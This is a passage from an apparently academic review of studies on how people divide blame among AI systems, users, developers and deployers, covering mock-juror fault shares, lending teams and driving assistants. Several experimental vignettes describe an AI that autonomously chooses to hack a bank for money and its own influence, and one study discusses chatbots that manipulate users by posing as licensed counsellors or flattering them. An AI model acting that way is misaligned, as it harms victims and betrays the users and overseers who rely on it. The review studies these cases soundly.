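The *absolute* measure supposes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share. There are legal precedents for this. An employer generally answers for an employee's fault, and a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product. The EU applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Let V, D and U be the percentages for the victim, the deployer and the user, with 1 and 2 for the phase, and let *a* be the AI's percentage in the first phase. Then

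L_abs = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = a − (D₂ − D₁)

The two expressions are equal because the victim, the deployer and the user must together gain exactly what the AI loses.

The *proportional* measure supposes that the other three should keep their relative sizes, so each first-phase percentage is multiplied by 100/(100 − a). American courts usually do something similar when one of several wrongdoers cannot pay. In one California case, the remaining wrongdoers' shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. Leakage is then whatever the victim and user receive beyond their rescaled percentages:

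L_prop = [V₂ − 100V₁/(100 − a)] + [U₂ − 100U₁/(100 − a)] = 100D₁/(100 − a) − D₂

Three jurors gave identical answers on the manuscript case in the first phase: victim 10%, deployer 40%, user 35% and AI 15%. If the deployer took over the AI's share, the second-phase answer would be victim 10%, deployer 55% and user 35%. If the AI's share were instead divided among the other three in proportion to their original shares, the answer would be about 11.8%, 47.1% and 41.2%.

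| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | L_abs | L_prop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

P167 moved all 15 points to the deployer, so nothing leaked. The proportional figure is negative because the deployer received more than its rescaled percentage. P099 thought that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", and gave the victim 2 more points and the user 6 more. That is an absolute leakage of 8 points but almost no proportional leakage, because P099's answer matches the rescaled percentages in round numbers. P033 gave the victim 15 more points and the user 10 more, taking 15 from the AI and 10 from the deployer. This counts as leakage by both measures.

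Across all the cases, jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 answers. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%): to the victim alone in 23, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). Nguyen and colleagues excluded two answers from this measure because they had given the AI 100%, which left no other shares to rescale. They ignored gains of up to 1 point or a tenth of the AI's original percentage, whichever was larger.

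Anyone who claims that jurors turn against victims and users once they can't blame the AI should cite the 27%, because a juror like P099 has not changed their view of anyone. The 73% is relevant to who ends up paying. If each defendant pays only for its own fault and the user has no money, the author in the manuscript case would recover $55,000 under P167's answer, $47,000 under P099's and $30,000 under P033's. But calling the difference a leak means accepting that the deployer should have taken over the AI's share, and Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to that.

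Both percentages may also partly reflect jurors changing their minds for other reasons. No group of jurors divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so we don't know how much the answers would have changed anyway. The news about the AI's legal status doesn't explain P033's lower figure for the deployer, which looks like a change of mind about the deployer.

The order of the jurors' percentages was easier to predict than their size. Nguyen and colleagues used the path model to rank the victim, deployer and user by whether each had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When one party ranked above another, jurors gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if they had assigned their percentages to the parties at random. When two parties had the same rank, their percentages were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the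 time, against 27% at random. Yes-or-no questions may be too crude to predict exact percentages, or jurors' exact percentages may be partly arbitrary. In either case, a difference of a few points between two parties means little.

The third phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings when the law has a sharp threshold, such as contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1% at fault receives nothing. None of the four rules tested had a clear effect by itself, and together they made findings on the side of the threshold that favours the victim only 3.9 percentage points more common (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

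### Responsible in which sense?

In any format, the question's wording determines which kind of responsibility raters judge. Studies can easily confound wording with format. *Blaming the Victim of Acquaintance Rape*, a review, reports that researchers typically measure blame on a rating scale but responsibility as a percentage. If the two results differ, it is unclear whether the concept or the format explains the difference. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses separate tasks for responsibility and blame, because mitigating information can reduce blame while responsibility remains.

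Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, used the same rating scale to ask about different concepts of responsibility. They ran two surveys of about 200 Americans each. The cases involved real defendants from Florida, whom a program called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending or missing their court date. In the first survey, either an AI program or a human adviser recommended whether to grant bail, and a judge always followed the advice. In the second, which was more hypothetical, an AI program or a human judge made the decision. Every participant read eight cases, half with an AI and half with a human, and rated statements about the AI or human in each case from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

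The statements covered eight senses of responsibility, with blame and praise counted as one. The numbers below show how much more participants agreed with each statement when it was about a human. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Statement about the AI or human | Adviser | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Has the authority to do this | 0.75* | 0.89* |
| Has the skills to do this | 0.65* | 0.80* |
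| Has this as its task | 0.33* | 0.28* |
| Should ensure that this happens | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Caused the outcome | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Deserves blame | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Deserves praise | 0.13 | 0.46* |
| Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |

Participants considered humans more responsible in the senses that concern a job and its duties. They did not clearly distinguish humans from AI when judging who caused the outcome, deserved blame or owed compensation. They also expected AI judges to justify their decisions as much as they expected human judges to, but they praised human judges more. They did not praise human advisers more than AI advisers.

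The equal blame is less striking given that participants agreed less with the statements about blame and compensation than with any others, whether the case involved a human or an AI. If people see little to blame in a bail decision, any difference in blame between the human and the AI is likely to be small. Lima and colleagues suggest that agreement about compensation was low because of the setting, since many American states pay nothing to people they have wrongly imprisoned. The statements also left out the program's developer, so participants who blamed the developer could not say so.

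Lima and colleagues think the equal blame fits the path model, because participants saw humans and AI as equally causal. This is only partly convincing, because in that model blame for an unintended harm also depends on obligation and capacity, and participants rated the AI lower on both. Under the model, they should have blamed the AI less, unless blame was already too low to fall much further.

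The surveys also show that wording can change ratings. Half the participants rated statements about protecting the defendant's rights, and the other half rated statements about preventing further offences. Among those judging decision-makers, the wording about rights raised agreement by 1.02 points that the AI or human had caused the outcome, and by 1.05 points that it had the authority to act. Both effects are larger than any difference between humans and AI in the table. In the heating case, "Was Hearth responsible for keeping the tenant warm?" and "Was Hearth responsible for preventing hypothermia?" might also get different answers.

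### Blame, punishment and payment

People who blame an AI may also want to punish it, although they don't expect punishment to achieve much. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 Americans about offences by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' ratings for punishment averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. They also rated the machines as barely aware of what they had done (0.54, compared with 1.92 for the humans).

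Participants who judged machines mostly doubted that punishing one would deter it from future offences or satisfy the desire for retribution, though they did think machines could learn from their wrongdoing. They opposed letting machines own assets, without which a machine could not pay for the harm it does. Lima and colleagues describe this as a conflict between the desire to punish machines and the belief that it wouldn't work. The desire was moderate, however, at 1.42, slightly below the middle of the scale. Participants who expected punishment to deter machines also wanted more of it, so at least some held consistent views.

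Questions about payment direct attention back to humans. *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2023) asked 572 people how much the users and developers of machines should pay in damages in 37 scenarios. Participants held both legally responsible but expected developers to pay more. They couldn't choose the machine as a payer, so this doesn't contradict the finding that people blame machines. It is consistent to think that Hearth deserves most of the blame, that punishing it would be pointless, and that Norvane should pay the hospital bill.

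### Which format to use

A study of whether loss of control changes how people judge the developer should use a separate scale for each party and present the parties in random order. It should ask about causation, blame, punishment and payment in separate questions that each name the harm, such as "How much blame does Norvane deserve for the tenant's hypothermia?" If it reports an average for the AI, it should also report how many raters refused to blame the AI at all.

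Rankings are suitable for finding out whom people would hold responsible first, for example when a regulator has to decide whom to investigate. Raters should be able to rank two parties equally and to mark a party as not responsible. Without those options, the ranking will show an order even where raters see none.

Shares are best for questions about dividing something limited, such as damages. If the question is how a court would divide damages, the list should include only parties that can pay, plus the victim if the victim's own fault reduces the award. To study what happens to the AI's share when the AI is taken off the list, researchers should have some raters answer twice with the AI listed both times, and subtract the changes those raters make anyway.

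Readers should check what a published percentage measures. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, 36% of mock jurors gave the AI any fault, even a single point, in at least one case. That figure could easily be misquoted as the AI's share of the blame.

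## What people answer for user failure, developer failure and loss of control

People blame an AI more than the person who gave it the task when the AI chooses a harmful method by itself, but they blame the person more if the person ordered that method. The best evidence comes from five experiments in which Carro and Lagnado varied their story about the bank break-in. None of the five isolates a developer failure, so evidence on that has to come from other stories.

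Carro and Lagnado recruited native English-speaking adults in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read one version of the story and scored every party in it from 0 to 100 on four questions: how far the party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how far it could have foreseen the losses, and how likely the losses would have been without its contribution. On the last question, which is counterfactual, a low score means that the party made a large difference.

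### From a user's order to an AI's choice

Study 1 had 50 participants and used only the loss-of-control version. In it, an ordinary user, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI considers various options before deciding to hack the bank.

Study 2 divided about 160 participants among three versions of the story. In the user failure version, Brown tells the AI to get the money by breaking into the bank's accounts. The loss of control version repeats the story from Study 1. In the third version, the AI also chooses the goal. Brown gives no instruction and only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign. The AI then concludes that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank. Brown's campaign comes up in all three versions because the third would otherwise have no human contribution to rate.

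Each cell gives the mean for the AI and then the mean for the user.

| Version | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability | Likelihood without the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: AI chose the means | 80.4 / 42.2 | 78.4 / 45.0 | 67.9 / 38.1 | 16.1 / 38.3 |
| Study 2: user chose the means | 62.2 / 82.0 | 47.4 / 86.7 | 51.9 / 81.0 | 21.8 / 24.0 |
| Study 2: AI chose the means | 79.5 / 50.9 | 73.7 / 49.7 | 68.9 / 42.3 | 19.0 / 41.0 |
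| Study 2: AI chose the means and the goal | 78.1 / 48.0 | 73.2 / 49.4 | 69.3 / 41.3 | 29.1 / 48.3 |

Every difference between the AI and the user in this table is statistically significant except one. The exception is that when the user ordered the hack, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the AI as without the user.

Participants in Study 1 probably weren't just blaming whoever was closest to the theft. In Study 2, the AI empties the accounts in all three versions, yet the user gets far more blame for ordering it. The reasons participants wrote in Study 1 also suggest that other factors mattered. Carro and Lagnado classified 26% of these reasons as being about intention or foresight, 20% about autonomy and 18% about breaking a norm.

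Carro and Lagnado explain this by suggesting that people look for the party that acted knowingly, on purpose and without outside constraint. Participants seem to see an AI that carries out an order more as a mechanism that passes on the user's intention. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues in which both parties were human. Participants in that experiment generally saw the person who carried out the act as more of a cause than the person who prompted it, perhaps because a human can refuse.

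The wording of the stories explains part of the size of the effect. Brown is "a malicious user" in the user-failure story and just "a user" in the other versions. The loss-of-control story states that the AI "took the initiative", that it decided "autonomously", and that Brown never asked it to commit a crime. Participants were therefore told who was in control, whereas people reading about a real incident usually have to work this out from incomplete reports. Those readers' ratings would probably differ less between user failure and loss of control.

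The user's foreseeability score halves when he no longer orders the hack, which makes sense. The AI's scores are harder to explain. Participants gave it 52 when it followed the order and 69 when it chose the hack, though it does the same thing to the same accounts in every version. An AI ordered to break into a bank has at least as much reason to expect losses as one that comes up with the idea. Participants may think that a system following orders doesn't look ahead. Or they may have decided first how much to blame the AI and then adjusted their rating of its foresight to match, as Alicke's theory predicts. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since the same people rated both blame and foreseeability.

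### Does any blame go missing?

It is tempting to look for the philosophers' responsibility gap in Study 2 by adding up the blame.

When the user chose the means, the AI scored 47.4 and the user 86.7, so the AI's share of the total was 35%. When the AI chose the means, it scored 73.7 and the user 49.7, which raised the AI's share to 60%. The user's score fell by 37 points while the AI's rose by only 26, so the total fell by about 11 points, from 134.1 to 123.4.

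Those 11 points are weak evidence of a gap, because participants weren't dividing up a fixed amount of blame and the difference could be chance. Carro and Lagnado tested whether blame averaged over the two parties differed between the three versions, which is equivalent to testing the total, and found no significant difference (p = 0.196). Even a reliable fall could be explained without a gap. Ordering a bank robbery is much worse than making a vague request, so there is less wrongdoing to blame anyone for when the request is vague.

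The fall in the user's own score is more relevant. Someone who believes that software can't be responsible for anything has to disregard the AI's 74 points, which leaves one human whose blame dropped from 87 to 50. That is a large drop, but 50 is still well above zero. Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible. This is a good reply to anyone who predicts that people will stop blaming humans, but it doesn't answer the philosophers' question of whether blaming those humans is fair.

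### When the AI also chooses the goal

Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the means barely changed how much people blamed the AI (73.7 to 73.2) or the user (49.7 to 49.4). Each group had just over 50 people, so the true differences could still be about ten points in either direction, but an effect as large as that of choosing the means is very unlikely.

One explanation is that participants care about whether the AI itself chose to commit the crime. In both versions it did, and nobody made it do so. On the path model, a rater who judges the theft intentional then weighs the AI's reasons, and wanting influence is hardly a better excuse than wanting to please a user.

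The story may also be a poor test because Brown tells the AI that he needs money and the AI goes after money, so the goal is still partly his. Making money is also harmless in itself. A stronger test would have the AI adopt a goal the user never mentioned, as Hearth does in one version of the heating story, or a goal that is harmful however the AI pursues it.

Brown's score in this version is hard to explain. Participants put his blame at 49 on average, even though he gave no instruction. The standard deviation was 35 points, so many participants must have scored him well above or below that average. He was also the only human on the list, so participants who thought that some human must be to blame for a hacked bank had nobody else to choose.

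### Swapping the human and the AI

In Study 3, which recruited 160 people, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gives the instruction and Brown does the hacking without help. In one version, the AI tells him to get money by breaking into the bank. In the other, it tells him only to "generate money quickly", and the hack is his idea.

| Version | Party | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability | Likelihood without the party |
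|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ordered the hack | AI | 56.3 | 57.3 | 64.8 | 30.8 |
| | Human | 84.4 | 87.1 | 75.6 | 29.3 |
| AI asked only for money | AI | 27.4 | 25.9 | 32.4 | 46.3 |
| | Human | 92.7 | 93.9 | 80.7 | 22.6 |

Setting these scores beside those from Study 2 shows how much blame a human and an AI receive for the same conduct.

| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
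| Ordered the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out the order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every row. The gap was largest, at 40 points, when the human or AI carried out an order. Participants seem to have accepted following orders as a partial excuse for an AI but not for a person. The gap was smallest, at 20 points, when the human or AI chose to hack, so participants judged an AI more like a human when it acted independently.

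These comparisons are less secure than those within Study 2, because participants weren't randomly assigned to the stories. Those in Study 3 were recruited later and were about seven years older on average. The swapped stories are also stranger. One calls the AI "rogue", and in both the AI turns out to want money for its own political campaign. Participants who find that absurd may well put most of the blame on the human.

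Study 3 also helps explain the missing blame. The two scores add up to 144 when the human carried out the AI's order, and to 120 when the human chose to hack. This drop of 24 points is more than twice the drop in Study 2, even though the decision-maker was now a person, whom anyone can hold responsible. A falling total therefore doesn't show that blame is lost because a machine made the decision. In both studies, the total falls when the party giving the instruction no longer asks for a crime.

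### Adding a developer

Study 4 added the company that made the AI. It again recruited 160 people and analysed responses from 159. In the user failure scenario, Brown orders the hack. The developer had found in testing that its AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the loss of control scenario, Brown asks only for money and goes grocery shopping while the AI works. The developer had not tested the system properly, and experts say proper tests could have predicted the failure.

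The paper's main text gives Study 5's results where Study 4's should be. These means are in the appendix, where readers can also check the statistical tests.

| Version | Party | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability | Likelihood without the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hack, developer ignored its test results | User | 85.7 | 87.5 | 71.3 | 58.8 |
| | AI | 54.3 | 49.2 | 53.5 | 23.8 |
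| | Developer | 77.9 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 28.7 |
| AI chose to hack, developer tested too little | User | 38.1 | 36.4 | 25.1 | 57.4 |
| | AI | 73.3 | 68.5 | 60.5 | 18.7 |
| | Developer | 81.8 | 82.2 | 61.7 | 27.5 |

In the loss of control scenario, participants blamed the developer more than the AI that robbed the bank. The blame scores for the two humans total 119, compared with 50 for the only human in the matching version of Study 2. So people who are willing to blame an AI heavily will blame a human at least as heavily if a human in the story also did something wrong. The AI's share of the total blame fell from 60% to 37%, although its own score was only 5 points lower.

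Participants blamed the developer about equally in both versions, at 78 and 82, but they rated the danger as more foreseeable when the developer had seen it in its own tests (81) than when it hadn't looked (62). They evidently did not accept ignorance as an excuse from a company that could have found out. This fits Alicke's point that people blame those who bring about their own lack of control. It also counts against a simple reading of the path model in which less foresight means less blame. It is consistent with a more careful reading, since the model's criterion is what someone *could* have foreseen, and this developer could have run the tests.

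The user's counterfactual scores are also surprising. In Study 2, participants who read that Brown had ordered the hack thought the losses unlikely without him (24). In Study 4, where the story included the developer, the score rose to 59. Participants may have reasoned that if a company releases an AI that can attack banks, some other criminal will use it. But they blamed Brown about equally in both studies (87 and 88), so the chance that someone else would have done the same apparently did not reduce his blame.

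### Whom the developer relieves of blame

Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer reduced ratings of the user but not of the AI. In the loss of control case, the user's blame fell from 49.7 in Study 2 to 36.4 in Study 4 (p = 0.044), while the AI's fell from 73.7 to 68.5, which was not significant. They suggest that adding a human to the story affects only judgments of other humans.

The evidence for this is weak. One fall was significant and the other wasn't, but that doesn't show that the two falls differ. Showing that requires a test of the difference itself, called an interaction, and Carro and Lagnado found no significant interaction for causality, blame or foreseeability. Study 4 also changes the story in other ways, leaving out Brown's political campaign and adding his shopping trip. The trip should have increased his blame, so it can't explain the fall. Leaving out the campaign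 might explain it, if participants in Study 2 thought worse of Brown for wanting money for politics.

Study 1, which has neither the campaign nor a developer, provides another comparison. Blame there was 45.0 for the user and 78.4 for the AI. In Study 4 the user's blame is 9 points lower and the AI's is 10 points lower, so on this comparison the developer reduces blame for both about equally. The safer conclusion is that a careless developer slightly reduces the blame on the user and the AI when the AI acted by itself, and that nobody yet knows whose blame falls more. When the user ordered the hack, the developer's presence did not reduce the blame on either.

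### Splitting the AI in two

An AI agent usually consists of a language model, which interprets the request and plans, and software tools that carry out the plan. For Study 5, Carro and Lagnado again recruited 160 people, and they described the model and the tools as separate parties. The model turns Brown's request into steps, and an "agentic tool" collects the passwords and transfers the money.

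| Version | Party | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability | Likelihood without the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hack | User | 88.7 | 92.9 | 82.1 | 20.2 |
| | Language model | 51.8 | 48.1 | 50.1 | 21.2 |
| | Tool | 56.7 | 49.7 | 51.0 | 18.8 |
| AI chose to hack | User | 25.0 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 31.4 |
| | Language model | 68.7 | 69.9 | 57.3 | 24.1 |
| | Tool | 78.4 | 79.3 | 63.5 | 20.7 |

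In the loss of control scenario, participants blamed the tool more than the model that directed it. The difference is modest (p = 0.039) but surprising, because an engineer would say that the model made the decision. Carro and Lagnado think participants blamed the tool more because it was closer to the theft, as people do when both agents are human. The result is harder to interpret because the story says that the tool acted "autonomously".

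Splitting the AI into a language model and a tool did not reduce its blame. The two components' blame scores averaged 74.6, compared with 73.7 for the undivided AI in Study 2. Carro and Lagnado report that the AI's causality score fell from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the score for the language model alone. The two components averaged 73.5, so the fall is about half as large.

The split lowered the user's blame the most. His blame was 28.2, which is 22 points lower than in Study 2 and 17 points lower than in Study 1. No human had been added to the story, so this counts against the idea that only new humans reduce the blame on other humans. A simpler explanation is that participants blame the user less when the story lists more other parties or gives more detail about what happened after his request. A company that wanted to protect itself or its customers from blame could exploit this by describing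 its product as a chain of components.

### Developer failure in hiring and hospitals

One version of Study 4 combines the developer's lapse with a criminal user, and the other combines it with an AI that decides to commit a crime, so neither is a pure developer failure. A pure case would have a blameless user and a system that malfunctions, as Hearth does when it misreads an occupied flat.

The cases in *Blaming Humans and Machines* come closer. They are about a firm's AI that rejects a job applicant and a hospital's AI that makes an emergency patient wait. Nobody in the stories orders a bad decision, and the AI doesn't pursue a plan of its own. The study calls the firm and the hospital "users", but they are deployers. The table gives mean blame on the study's scale from 0 to 6.

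| Case | AI | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant rejected, no reason given | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| Applicant rejected for lack of experience | 2.68 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| Applicant rejected for being a woman | 3.18 | 5.25 | 5.07 |
| Patient waits eight hours, then gets medication | 2.74 | 4.02 | 4.35 |
| Patient waits eight hours and dies | 3.54 | 4.47 | 5.17 |

The hiring figures come from 209 participants and the hospital figures from 538. A separate hospital study with 406 participants produced similar numbers.

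The AI received less blame than either organisation in every row. When the AI gave the applicant's sex as its reason for rejecting her, the developer received 1.74 points more blame than when the AI gave no reason, but the AI itself received no more. People appear to have treated the discrimination as a defect that someone introduced or failed to remove. They also gave the AI the lowest ratings for duty. When asked how responsible each party was for making sure the decision was correct, the larger hospital group gave the AI 3.27, the developer 4.33 and the hospital 4.93.

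So the AI received more blame than the humans only in the bank stories where it chose the crime and no human on the list had done anything clearly wrong. This compares studies with different scales, harms and parties, and a proper test would put a malfunction and a choice into the same story. The hiring and hospital cases also leave out what the developer knew. A participant could suppose that the firm had asked for a system that preferred men, which would make the case one of misuse by the deployer.

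One of the hospital studies tried to change how autonomous the AI seemed by telling half the participants that it had learned whom to prioritise from past decisions, without explicit rules from its developers. This hardly affected how much control they thought the developer had over its decisions, and it had no significant effect on blame for anyone. In the bank stories, by contrast, the AI's blame differed by 26 points depending on who chose the means. What the AI did in the case being judged, such as considering several options and picking a crime, seems to matter much more to people than whether it learned its own rules.

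### When nobody knows whether the behaviour was designed

With real chatbots, people often can't tell whether a company intended a harmful behaviour or the model learned it in training. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people about eleven such scenarios, based on reported incidents. For each scenario, participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one. If they saw manipulation, the interviewer asked who was responsible.

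Participants' answers depended on the scenario. When a chatbot claimed to be a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user, and 2 said nobody was. When a chatbot supplied academic references that it had probably made up, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. When a chatbot flattered someone who had asked it to guess their IQ, 6 participants held the user responsible, and one of them said that users "just blindly trust" it.

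A fake licence number looks like something a company decided on or at least tolerated, whereas made-up references are a well-known weakness of language models. People who see a design decision will naturally look for whoever made it. Shi and colleagues report remarks that fit this reading. One participant accused the company of deliberately making the model behave that way, while another thought the model itself might be biased. Some couldn't decide, including one who said that a disclaimer from the company put it "in a grey area".

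The scenarios differ in many ways besides whether the behaviour looks designed, so the interviews can't establish that this difference changed people's answers. All the participants were under 30, and many studied or worked in computing. But the same people gave different answers to different scenarios, so the variation can't come from some of them being more willing in general to blame machines. The answers to one scenario don't show how people view chatbots in general.

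### How far the bank results carry

The same caution applies to the bank experiments, which all use one story. Hacking a bank is a serious crime that normally takes planning, which encourages people to see intention in whoever does it. People might blame an AI less for deleting the wrong files or giving a dangerous dose, even if it had chosen the method itself. The user failures are also all deliberate crimes. The closest case to a careless user is the version in which Brown goes shopping, but that version also includes a careless developer and an AI that decides to steal.

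The published sample sizes don't quite add up. Study 2 recruited 159 people but lists groups of 54, 56 and 52, which makes 162. Some of the statistical tests imply eight more participants than the 160 recruited for Study 3, and one more than the number recruited for Study 5. Discrepancies this small can't produce a difference of 26 or 37 points, but they matter more for borderline results, such as the effect of the developer on the user's blame.

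Nobody seems to have repeated the bank experiments yet. The closest study from 2026 is *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, by Liu and Li, who work in China and used a different kind of case. Their 300 participants, aged 18 to 35, read about a legal recommendation that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, the AI only searched and organised documents. In another, it drafted a recommendation that a human reviewer could inspect and change. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors. Participants rated responsibility from 1 to 7.

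| AI's part in the decision | Human reviewer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Drafted a recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 |

As in the bank story, participants assigned less responsibility to the human and more to the AI as the AI did more, and the AI again ended up with more than the human. This result makes it less likely that the shift depends on hacking or on British and American participants. The sum of the two scores rose from 7.55 to 8.63, whereas it fell in the bank story, which is another reason not to treat such sums as evidence of a responsibility gap.

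The support is limited, though. Liu and Li simultaneously changed what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could step in, and they acknowledge that the effect could come from any of these. Their AI was also doing its assigned job, so the case is not a loss of control. Participants didn't rate a developer, and the responsibility score mixes legal responsibility, blame and duty. The study's records also lack the method of random assignment and the reasons for leaving out 18 people.

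Participants in all of these studies gave opinions that had no consequences for them, and an AI that received a high score may receive a lower one when the question is more demanding. When mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had to divide a fixed amount of legal fault, only 36% of them gave the AI any. The participants who gave the bank-robbing AI 74 out of 100 had no legal definition to apply and could blame it without lowering anyone else's score.

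## When a human and an AI share the task

In the bank stories, the AI acts alone between the user's request and the theft, and participants read exactly who made each choice. Many AI systems instead work alongside a person, as when a loan officer and a model assess applications together or a car steers while its driver watches the road. If something goes wrong, both may have made a mistake, or nobody may know which of them did. People then tend to hold the human more responsible than the AI, whereas they do the opposite when an AI decides by itself to rob a bank.

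### A lending team with an unexplained mistake

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 US residents. Participants read about a bank employee who assesses loan applications with one teammate, who was an AI system for some participants and a human colleague for the rest. An audit later found that "the team" had made a mistake but did not identify which member had made it. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the employee).

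The employee was the participant ("you") in some versions and a stranger in others. The last column gives the difference in points, followed by Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Researchers usually consider a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Study | Mistake | Employee | Score beside an AI | Score beside a human | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
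| 1 (302 people) | Discrimination | You | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 (0.24) |
| 2 (602 people) | Falsified client finances | Stranger | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 (0.71) |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Stranger | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 (0.60) |
| 3 (296 people) | Loans too large to repay | You | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 (0.52) |
| 4 (601 people) | Discrimination | Stranger | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 (0.40) |
| 4 | Discrimination | You | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 (0.46) |

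Nyilasy and colleagues give the first mean for the falsified finances as 65.6 in their overview but 64.6 in their results. Only 64.6 fits the overall effect of 12.15 points they report for Study 2, so the largest difference is probably 13 points, not the 14 in their overview.

In every version, participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI, and it made little difference whether the mistake ruined clients or only created extra paperwork. Nyilasy and colleagues are most struck that people did this when judging themselves, and argue that the effect overcomes the usual tendency to deflect blame. But the two tendencies seem to coexist. In Study 4, participants gave themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they gave a stranger, whoever the teammate was. In Study 1, they still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI.

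Nyilasy and colleagues also think that participants had no good reason to favour either teammate, so a fair answer would have been an even split. That is debatable, because someone who reads that a bank has paired an employee with an AI may reasonably assume that the employee is supposed to check the AI's work. They wouldn't have the same reason to assume this about two colleagues with the same job.

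The slider itself may explain part of the effect. A participant who thinks software can't be responsible for anything has to move it all the way to the human end. If 30% of participants did that and everyone else chose the middle, the mean would be 65 and the standard deviation 23, almost exactly the figures for the AI teams in Study 2. Many other patterns of answers would produce the same two figures, but Nyilasy and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check which pattern occurred.

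### Is it because the AI seems less free?

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People think an AI works within limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who could have acted differently. In Study 2, participants also used sliders to indicate which teammate had more autonomy, such as freedom in planning the work or opportunity to decide without consulting anyone. The employee scored about 71 when paired with an AI and 53 with another human.

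A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.15 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.9), or a little under half. The analysis doesn't explain the rest.

Even the 5.3 points are uncertain, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Someone who had just put most of the responsibility on the employee might have rated autonomy to match. To show that autonomy causes the effect, researchers would have to vary it, for instance by telling some participants that the AI could approve loans without the employee's consent. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority or the human had to follow a fixed procedure.

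The researchers also tested two rival explanations. In Study 3, having an AI as a teammate did not make participants feel their own worth was threatened, so they weren't taking responsibility to prove their value. In Study 4, participants rated the AI as having less of a mind than a human teammate, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. The comparison with autonomy isn't quite fair, though, because answers in the same format tend to agree more. The autonomy questions used the same kind of slider as the responsibility questions, while participants rated the teammate's mind on a separate scale from 1 to 7.

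Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister any of the four studies, so they did not publicly commit to predictions and analyses before collecting data. This matters most for Study 1, whose main result (p = 0.036) is weak enough that a few convenient choices in the analysis could have produced it. The effects in the other three studies are larger and much less likely to be due to chance, but all four studies are about bank lending.

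### Driving assistants: mere tools that share the credit

An AI partner can also reduce the responsibility assigned to a person, depending on what the AI partner is compared with. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, while *Intelligence brings responsibility* compared an active AI assistant with an inactive one.

The 746 participants in its main study read about a driver at a junction with poor visibility, where a car with right of way is approaching. The assistant warns the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the driver either crashes or avoids the other car. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were on a scale from −100 to 100, so differences are twice as large as on a scale from 0 to 100. When the driver crashed, participants rated the driver as less responsible and the assistant as more responsible if the assistant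 was active than if it was inactive.

Participants rated the active assistant 86 points more responsible for an avoided crash than for a crash. They held the driver and the assistant about equally responsible for avoiding the crash, but when the crash happened, they rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant.

One explanation is that people generally give advisers more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones. A simpler explanation is that the warning made the difference when the driver avoided the crash, whereas a driver who crashed anyway had failed to use it.

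Participants did all this while strongly agreeing that the assistant was a tool. A follow-up study with 194 people described a similar warning system without AI. People again rated the driver somewhat less responsible when the system was active, but they did not rate the system more responsible. This suggests that the word "AI" makes people willing to hold a device responsible, though the two groups were recruited separately. Both studies were preregistered.

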